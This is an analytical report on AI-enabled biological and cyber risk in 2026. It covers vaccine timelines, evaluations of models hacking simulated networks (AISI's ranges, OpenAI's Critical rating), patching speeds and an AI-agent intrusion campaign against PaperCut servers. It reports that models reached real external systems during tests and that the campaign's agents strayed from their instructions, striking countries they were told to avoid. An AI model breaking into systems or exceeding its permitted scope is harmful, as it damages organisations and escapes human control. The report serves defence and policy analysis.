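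Protective equipment doesn't always protect people. According to *Reducing the risk of tuberculosis transmission for HCWs in high incidence settings* (2021), many hospitals in poorer countries can't afford to test and maintain their ultraviolet systems, so the systems stay out of order for months or years. The same review stresses that a trained person should check the fit of a respirator, because a leaky one gives false confidence. Britain's first gas masks in 1915 had a similar problem.

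Respirators had existed for decades by 2020, but early shortages that year pushed health systems to consider disinfecting and reusing single-use ones, as *Strengthening patient safety through biosafety and infection prevention measures during COVID-19* (2026) describes. A stockpile can prevent such shortages only if governments buy it beforehand. Patel and colleagues think a single government could make the necessary investments, but they assume that officials would act quickly and the public would widely comply. Under their plan, respirators would go first to essential workers, and most people would stay at home. Defences against a pathogen that persists and multiplies in the environment are further off, because people would need filtered shelters, and engineers still have to build and test prototypes.

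### Vaccines and drugs

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body uses to make part of a pathogen, which teaches it to recognise that pathogen. To target a new pathogen, manufacturers can change only the instructions and keep much of the production process. This made vaccine design very fast during COVID-19, but design was a small part of the work.

| Step | Date | Days after the sequence |
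|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's sequence | January 2020 | 0 |
| First person receives a trial dose | 16 March 2020 | About 65 |
| First authorisation based on a large trial | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| Half the world's people have had a first dose | Around November 2021 | About 660 |

Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days, and the first trial dose followed about two months later. Trials, production and official review took most of the remaining time before Britain authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech. Vaccines took about another eleven months to reach half of the world's people, and by then fewer than one person in ten in the poorest countries had received a dose. An AI system that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved only a few of the 660 days it took to reach half of the world.

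The 100 Days Mission aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. If the first COVID-19 vaccine had arrived on day 100 and delivery had taken as long as it did, half the world would have had a first dose after about 430 days. According to one model from Imperial College London, meeting the target could have averted 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. aghuff advises discounting this figure heavily, because the model assumes that the vaccines would have kept blocking transmission as the virus changed.

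The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress towards the target, found it "not yet achievable in many areas" in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Research funding for tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year, and several large donors made sharp cuts in 2025. Drugs are in the worst position, with few candidates reaching the middle stages of trials. The United States closed a network of antiviral research centres, and a new international coalition for developing treatments was due to start work in 2026 with limited money. There was progress, including wider vaccine production in Africa, but the secretariat judged that it did not make up for the cuts. The secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027.

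In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects, arguing that the vaccines' risks outweighed their benefits against respiratory viruses. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) urged Congress to restore the money, though its author co-founded a group that promotes mRNA medicine. The essay by aghuff treats the decision as partly defensible. Protection from COVID-19 vaccines faded, and in one set of US data on children and adolescents, protection against hospital admission dropped from 52% in the first four months to 19% by a year. But the cancelled projects also maintained skills and factories that might be needed against a pathogen that changes more slowly, for which a well-matched vaccine could end the emergency.

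Even if the 100 Days Mission succeeded, a disease could spread widely within those 100 days. Starting from 100 infections, a disease that doubled every week would reach about two million people by day 100. One that doubled every three days would in theory infect everyone in the world before day 80. Real outbreaks slow down as people avoid one another. During those weeks, only physical protection and changes in behaviour could do much to limit the spread.

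### Which side gains more from biology?

Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster of RAND concluded in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025) that biology currently favours attackers. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) describes the five asymmetries behind that judgement, four of which favour attackers.

The attacker's first advantage is speed, because a pathogen multiplies by itself after release, whereas people have to develop, test, produce and distribute a vaccine. The COVID-19 dates strongly support this. The second is cost, since an attack may cost a tiny fraction of the billions that vaccines, stockpiles and response staff require, and the defender has to keep paying. But comparing costs overstates this advantage, because governments have vastly more money than small groups, and much of what they spend also protects people from natural disease.

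The third asymmetry is the number of possible threats. There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants, but an attacker needs only one and can choose when and where to use it. The fourth is tolerance for failure. Attackers can try again after a failed experiment or a foiled plot, but a single failure of defence could be catastrophic.

Access to tools and knowledge is the only factor that favours the defender. Governments, universities and drug companies can work openly, with more money and better equipment, while attackers have to hide. The RAND team expects this advantage to shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to obtain.

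*The Defender's Advantage* argues the opposite. An attacker has to do many things in secret, and all of them must work. Defenders can build general tools, such as sequencing networks and mRNA factories, that help against every later threat, whereas an attacker has to start each new plot almost from nothing. aghuff is 76% confident that synthetic biology favours defenders in speed and generality, provided that governments govern and fund it properly.

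General tools such as respirators are a good answer to the third asymmetry because they don't need 1,500 versions. They answer the first only in part, because a vaccine designed in days still takes longer than that to deliver. RAND and aghuff both have a point about tolerance for failure. Suppose an attack has to get past five independent obstacles, each of which stops half of all attempts. A single attempt has about a 3% chance of success, which fits aghuff's view that plots are fragile. But the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 96%, which is RAND's worry. If each obstacle stopped 80% of attempts instead, the chance of at least one success in 100 would fall to about 3%. Moderate improvements to several obstacles can therefore matter more than a large improvement to one, although real obstacles are not fully independent.

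RAND's judgement also describes the present, while aghuff's argument is about a future that depends on investments governments have only partly made and in some cases have reversed. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, similarly accepts in a passage quoted by The Course Correct that there is "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", but thinks future technology could shift the balance towards defence. The pessimistic view has better evidence for 2026, though it is weakest on masks, clean air and broad sequencing, where defenders already know what to build.

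### What is missing

In August 2026 RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, they would limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse early and discourage people from attempting attacks. The lead author, Steph Guerra, is especially concerned about open biological tools and data. Guerra suggests letting only established scientists use the most sensitive data and keeping the rest public. Such restrictions could slow medical research, including research on defences.

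RAND also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, as does the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026). Like other forms of deterrence, preparedness would probably work less well against small groups than against states, and it works only if the attacker knows about it.

In its July update, the Bipartisan Commission put more weight on finding out what happened and who did it. It called for AI tools that could detect unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health, and for forensic methods that could distinguish natural outbreaks from engineered ones. It also called for secure facilities to test AI models before release, including open-weight models and specialised biological ones. These facilities take time to build, and the commission urged governments to assemble the data, staff and test sites before a crisis.

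*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), by RAND authors, also includes outbreak monitoring and attribution among its priorities, along with better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment. Some of the remaining work lacks people as well as money. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that, as far as they could tell, nobody anywhere worked full-time on securing benchtop DNA machines.

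## How far can AI carry out cyberattacks by itself?

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Three months later, British government testers reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had broken into a well-protected simulated company network in every attempt they completed, without human help. But no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Breaking into one company is also far from causing a catastrophe.

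### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find zero-days and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A hardened system is one whose owners have removed weak points and added protections. The second condition is that the model can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. The framework sets no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened", so whether a model meets either condition depends largely on OpenAI's judgement.

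OpenAI released its first model rated High for cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, was Critical. After more tests, it believed by 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). That judgement is firmer than OpenAI's precautionary High rating of ChatGPT agent in biology.

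Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded on these much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

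Tests led by human experts are more relevant to the first condition because they involved unknown flaws in well-protected software. Astra found such flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. These are only two systems, so the published evidence that Astra can do this in "many" hardened systems is rather weak. The best evidence for the rating came later and concerns the second condition.

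### The AI Security Institute's test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for them to attack. A model there has to plan an attack, link many steps together and recover when one fails.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network that the attacker can already reach. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

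AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had done so before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical equipment.

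| AISI's report | Range | Model | Attempts in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
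| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI also tracks progress with a set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster one. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models succeeded at almost all of them, so AISI can no longer use this set to measure the limit of their abilities.

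AISI therefore needed a harder range. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

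GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 of its 12, and an unrelated technical fault cut the other short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be below 100%, since a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

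*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The cost of the same result therefore fell by about 60% in the roughly eleven weeks between OpenAI's releases of the two models. The figures in many headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Some coverage compared that run with the five months AISI took to build the network, which is a different task from attacking it. AISI has not published a time for human experts on Zero Energy.

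The models' methods may matter more than their speed. AISI reports that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. It had not seen this on its ranges before. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

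### What Zero Energy left out

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can get them to do. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors use and restricts access to the strongest cyber abilities. As in biology, such measures do not cover stolen or open-weight models.

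Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists AISI's other caveats. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also a simpler network to navigate.

A long attack gives a security team many chances to stop it. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step attack, as in The Last Ones, and would always succeed if nobody intervened. If defenders have a 5% chance of stopping it at each step, it succeeds only about 19% of the time. If they have a 10% chance, it succeeds about 3% of the time. These percentages are invented, and real defenders do better at some steps than at others, but they illustrate how much a model's success rate might fall on a defended network. Cheap attempts matter because an attacker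 can keep trying. At $168 an attempt and a 19% success rate, each success would cost under $900 on average, if the attacker had plenty of similar targets and didn't mind alerting most of them.

A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no usernames or passwords, but in effect they began as intruders with a foothold in the network. Real intruders often get that far by deceiving an employee, so the starting position was not unrealistic. But the 12 successes don't measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test that separately on the next version of the range.

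Other limits of the test could make the models look weaker than they are, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI switched off internet access and did not try to find the most the models could do.

### A different result from Irregular

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, assessed GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI in September. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the same model took over a hardened network in every completed run.

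In FrontierCyber, the largest of Irregular's tests, the model must achieve an objective by attacking current software and devices that people can buy or download. The model often has to find a new flaw, because nobody has planted one. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
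| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty only loosely match how hard the challenges are for these models. The score of zero at the top level is therefore a less reliable guide to how far away the next success is than the labels suggest.

AISI and Irregular used the word "hardened" for different things. Irregular's challenges mostly concern individual products, some of which large companies have spent years protecting. AISI tested a whole network, with many computers, accounts and settings, in which an attacker needs only one route that works. Such a route can exist even if every product is sound, because people can make mistakes when they connect and configure the products. AISI's models also started inside the network. Zero Energy is the better guide to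 what might happen to a well-run company after an intruder gets in, while FrontierCyber is the better guide to whether a model can defeat the best-protected products in the world.

Irregular also tested multi-stage attacks, which are more similar to AISI's ranges, and those results agree fairly well with AISI's. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios. Its evasion score barely improved, at 52% compared with 51% for its predecessor. AISI's Zero Energy test had no defenders to evade, so it could not have exposed this weakness. The largest open question about what these models can do alone is probably how well they perform against a security team that is looking for them.

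Evidence from outside simulations is still limited. But Martin reported that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real external systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means.

### From one network to a catastrophe

An attack on one company can ruin it without endangering anyone else. To cause a catastrophe, intruders would probably have to break into many organisations, make several essential services fail together, and keep those services from recovering for a long time.

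AI has made the first of these much cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attack, a thousand attacks on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000 in model use. Human experts would need about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten working years, to carry out a thousand attacks on the Last Ones, a much easier network. The worms of 2003 and 2017 spread widely because all their victims had the same unrepaired flaw, but a model that can find a separate route through each network does not need its victims to share a flaw. The $168 does not include the cost of first getting into each network, however, and the model's developer would have a good chance of noticing a thousand attacks run through its own service.

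Making services fail together is harder. Imagine a region with five electricity companies, any of which could keep the hospitals running, and an attacker with a 30% chance of disabling each one. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, all five companies fail about 0.2% of the time. If one successful attack on a shared supplier would disable all five, the figure could be close to 30%. The risk of a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how much essential services have in common, which tests of a single network cannot measure.

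An attacker would also have to get from office computers to the machines that run pumps, turbines or signals. The Last Ones and Zero Energy imitate office networks, but Cooling Tower involves such machines. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was not good evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment. Three successes in May on a small, undefended range don't establish that a model could disable a real power station, which may have manual controls and staff who know how to use them.

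The length of an outage can matter more than its size. Hospitals have generators and shops have stock, so a day without electricity would kill far fewer people than a month without it. Large attacks can lengthen recovery because the victims compete for the same specialists. If ten repair teams can each restore one organisation a week, ten victims recover within a week, but a hundred victims take ten weeks. AI might also speed up recovery, though neither Zero Energy nor Irregular's challenges test this.

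### What official bodies expect

The NCSC called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A month earlier, in its annual review, the agency said it was "highly likely" that criminals or others would use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). In ransomware attacks, intruders lock an organisation's files and demand payment.

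*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from RUSI, a defence research institute in London, reports a broader forecast by the NCSC that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of about 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" means about 80% to 90%.

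These are forecasts of attacks, and most attacks on infrastructure are not catastrophes. A ransomware attack on a single water company would fulfil the first forecast even if the company kept supplying clean water. The second comes closer to predicting a catastrophe because it involves scale, but it gives no probability that services will fail together or stay down. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that if company leaders fail to act, they would have to explain themselves "when food isn't on shelves, lights aren't on, businesses have gone under", but he gave no date or probability for that outcome.

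Both forecasts depend only partly on models being able to defeat hardened networks. Horne blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years, and the review found that even attackers linked to foreign states often exploit flaws that already have a patch. If essential services run on old, unpatched systems, they may resemble The Last Ones more than Zero Energy, and a model was able to finish The Last Ones in April. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large share that become more vulnerable.

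There is reason to doubt that catastrophe will follow soon after capability. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in June that sceptics were pointing to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests but caused no cyber catastrophe when it launched. This counts against the most alarming predictions about that generation of models. It is weaker evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI's safeguards may have prevented some attacks that GPT-5.5 was capable of.

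Attackers' aims may also limit the damage. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but doubts that it will fundamentally change what they want. Criminals who want a ransom have a reason to let their victims recover, and a state that blacked out another country would risk retaliation. But a state might abandon that restraint in a war, and ransomware can still disrupt hospitals, as WannaCry did.

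The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" as AI changes cybersecurity, because they own the systems, can monitor and alter them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. It adds that they will benefit only if they invest and adopt AI with discipline.

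## Can defenders find and fix flaws fast enough?

Software makers are fixing flaws at record rates, but organisations that use the software often take weeks or months to install the fixes. Attackers can be much quicker. In a campaign that began on 31 August 2026, an attacker using AI agents broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in a print-management program, reaching the first victim within four hours of starting work. By late November, British officials were reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses.

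### From discovery to installation

Somebody discovers a flaw and reports it to the software's maker, who writes, tests and releases a patch. Thousands of customers may then have to install it, each with different equipment and different reasons to wait. Attackers can study the patch once it is released, so customers need to install it before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw.

Software makers have become much faster at fixing flaws in 2026. In remarks for the launch of the NCSC's annual review on 3 November, Richard Horne said that major providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin reported that the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Aspen Digital's finding that new models sped up discovery but not repair therefore seems out of date for the largest makers,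 though it may still hold for small companies and volunteer projects.

Customers have not kept up. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches. The median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, and organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. The 43 days can't be the median for that whole catalogue, because organisations would then have fixed half of the flaws, not 26%. It probably covers only the flaws that they patched. If so, the typical wait is longer than 43 days.

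The credit-rating company Moody's found that known exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Verizon's study, published in May, covered the previous year, so patching was already slowing down before Claude Mythos Preview and the large number of repairs that followed.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 newly published flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 240 a day. Catalogues listed 674 flaws as newly exploited in the same months. Zero Day Clock warns against dividing one figure by the other, partly because more organisations can now publish flaws officially. Still, few customers can install every fix at once, and nobody knows in advance which few hundred flaws attackers will choose.

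### How quickly attackers act

Estimates of attackers' speed vary widely. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, keeps a catalogue of exploited flaws. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) studied 1,656 of these flaws and found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its entry in the catalogue.

| Time from publication to listing as exploited | Flaws | Share | Running total |
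|---|---|---|---|
| Listed before publication | 62 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Same day | 151 | 9.1% | 12.9% |
| 1 to 7 days | 175 | 10.6% | 23.4% |
| 8 to 30 days | 117 | 7.1% | 30.5% |
| 31 to 365 days | 375 | 22.6% | 53.1% |
| More than a year | 776 | 46.9% | 100% |

These delays overstate how long attackers wait. CISA can list a flaw only after it learns of an attack. It also started the catalogue in November 2021, so a much older flaw shows a long delay even if attackers used it immediately.

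Security companies give far shorter times. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Checkmarx estimates that the median time to exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days in 2026, according to Heaton. However, figures for recent flaws can make this time look too short. Suppose attackers use half of the flaws they ever exploit within a week and the other half after two years. A study of flaws published in the past six months would count only the first half and report a median of less than a week.

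Fast and slow attacks are both common. About 13% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had been added by the day they were published, so customers had almost no chance to patch them in time. About 70% were added more than 30 days after publication, and a customer who installed every patch within a month would have fixed many of those flaws before they were attacked.

Quick attacks are especially hard on organisations that patch on a fixed schedule. Suppose a hospital installs patches once a month, and attackers start to use each flaw seven days after its patch appears. If patches appear on random days, attacks begin before the hospital has installed the patch about 77% of the time. With weekly patching, they never do. If attackers need only three days, the figures rise to 90% for monthly patching and 57% for weekly patching.

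CISA has shortened its deadlines for dealing with flaws, partly because hackers are using AI. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that since June, civilian federal agencies have had three days to deal with the most serious flaws. They can patch the affected system, disable it or take it off the internet. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says agencies previously had 14 to 21 days for most exploited flaws. The new deadline depends on whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Less urgent cases get 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade. Agencies have 180 days, until about 7 December 2026, to adopt the whole scheme.

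CISA set an even shorter deadline on Tuesday 27 October, when it gave agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, described a worldwide repair effort and reported that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. In December the NCSC advised British organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies. These are targets, though, and ordinary practice is much slower, as the 43-day and 87-day medians show.

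### Why defence is harder to automate

Better AI may not shorten the last step much. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why in September in the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically*. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker can usually tell whether a technique works, because it either gives access or it doesn't, so an AI agent can try something, see the result and try again.

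Defenders often get no such signal. If a company changes a firewall rule and no break-in follows, the new rule may have worked, or nobody may have attacked. A mistake also does a defender more harm. A failed attack may achieve nothing, while a bad patch can cut off all remote workers. Martin reports Chismon's conclusion that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do.

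Many of the delays are organisational problems that a better model doesn't solve. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists some of the NCSC's examples, such as finding money to replace an old server, scheduling a time when staff can interrupt a service to patch it, and getting approval for a change when nobody is certain what it might break.

Attackers can also tolerate a much higher error rate than defenders. An attacker's agent that fails 99 times out of 100 still breaks into ten of a thousand targets. But a defender may well switch off an agent that causes ten failures in a thousand changes, even though it succeeds 99% of the time.

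Chismon suggests that defenders start by using AI for low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. For riskier work, the NCSC offers a framework for judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Chismon accepts that making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem.

The contrast is less sharp for attackers who need to stay hidden. Intruders get no clear signal that they have escaped notice, and may learn of a mistake only when defenders cut off their access. This may be one reason GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor at evading detection in Irregular's tests, although it improved greatly at breaking in.

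### Defence that can be checked

The argument is weakest where defenders can check their work before applying it to a live system. Repairing code is the best example. A repair passes if the attack that used to work now fails and the program still passes its tests, and an AI system can run both checks on a copy of the program as often as needed.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, automated systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs for flaws, including some the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, or 80%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. The average patch took 45 minutes.

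In the simplified model of finding and fixing, better searching eventually reduces exposure if the repair rate is 80%. But DARPA's contest only went as far as producing patches. If customers installed half of those patches before attackers arrived, the effective repair rate would be 40%, and better searching on both sides would only increase exposure.

Evidence from working software supports this too. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that AI had found in Firefox and released the fixes, which showed that a capable software maker can act on a large number of AI discoveries. The British government's Project DROMOS, which uses advanced models to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks, began as a four-week pilot and expanded into live systems. Martin reports that it found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. This result covers only discovery, and someone still had to decide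 what to do about each problem.

A program's tests also catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. A patch can pass all of them and still break one customer's unusual set-up, which gives that customer a good reason to delay installing it. Trying the patch on a copy of the customer's system first would help, but many organisations don't have such a copy.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a notice of joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses of AI for defenders: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. Success is probably harder to check with each use in that list. In November GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, tested 46 models on detecting malicious activity and reconstructing attacks. Testers can score this work because they know the right answers in advance. Staff handling a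 real intrusion don't have those answers, and an automated response may have to act on the live system without them.

Chismon's argument is therefore a good guide to how fast customers can install patches, which is where the long delays occur, but not to how fast makers can write them.

### Attacks since the summer

On 22 September, patching was still at record levels, without a comparable rise in attacks. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes one large campaign that began on 31 August, when an attacker who was probably Russian-speaking started using AI agents against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to track and charge for printing. The agents ran on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

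*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agents broke into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, including 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The software's maker had confirmed attacks on the flaws and issued emergency patches in late August, so customers had a few days at most to install them. CISA's three-day deadline is 18 times the four hours the attacker needed to reach a first victim.

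The agents were unreliable. They collected passwords from 280 victims, but gained full administrative control of the network at only 12 organisations, or 3%. The attacker had also listed 28 countries to avoid, yet GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Russia and China. It was unclear whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or hand the access to somebody else.

This fits Chismon's argument closely. The agents strayed from their instructions and usually fell short of full control, yet the campaign still reached hundreds of organisations, whereas no hospital could accept an automated defender that unreliable. The campaign also shows that by the end of August 2026, an attacker with a downloadable model could turn newly known flaws into break-ins on several continents within hours. Stealing passwords from 280 organisations is far from a catastrophe, but an equally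 fast attack on a program that essential services share would be much more dangerous.

When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), and an AI attack tool was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

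Both statements can be true. Criminals who were already attacking companies may have switched to AI tools, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without changing the total. Or the evidence may have arrived too late for the review. "Marked" is also imprecise, so it is hard to tell how much total harm has changed. But officials can now point to AI-assisted attacks as well as patches.

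The NCSC found that attackers were using familiar weaknesses, and said that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This protection had existed for years, but the victims did not have it in place. The attackers' tools were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

### How long might attackers keep the advantage?

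The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, expects AI to favour attackers in the near term. AI can easily reduce the steps needed to find flaws, turn them into attacks and deceive employees. According to the review, monitoring, checking alerts and installing patches are harder to simplify because they involve several teams and many connected systems. In the longer term, AI could let defenders check, repair and watch their systems continuously. Attackers would find this advantage difficult to copy because they see far less of those networks than defenders do.

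The review gives no date for the change and describes speeding it up as the challenge of the next several years. It compares the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when people connected computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Major incidents eventually led to reporting rules, cyber insurance and safer ways of writing software, but that precedent is only partly comforting because the improvements came after the damage.

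*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that AI had on balance helped defenders by letting them do more and respond in real time. But it gave three reasons this might not last. Advanced AI costs money to run, so a defender may be unable to afford it across a whole network, while an attacker needs it at only one point. AI might eventually run entire attacks at machine speed. And unreliable AI hurts a careful defender more than an attacker who does not mind collateral damage.

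Events in 2026 support much of this. The PaperCut campaign came close to the automated attacks that CNAS described, and the attacker's errors did it little harm. Whether the argument about cost holds depends on the defender's budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs had a median cost of $168. At that price, a company that tested 500 systems every month would spend about $1 million a year, which a large bank could easily afford and a school could not. But prices are falling quickly, and a defender who already has the source code and settings should be able to search for flaws more cheaply than an outsider.

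CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Lohn's study, says the outcome depends on the people who design, buy and use systems. An AI component that replaces a gullible employee may have its own weaknesses, and putting more information or control in one place creates a more valuable target. Defenders can slow intruders down by adding delays and obstacles. If they do this well and keep up with newly discovered flaws, they could gain more from AI than attackers do.

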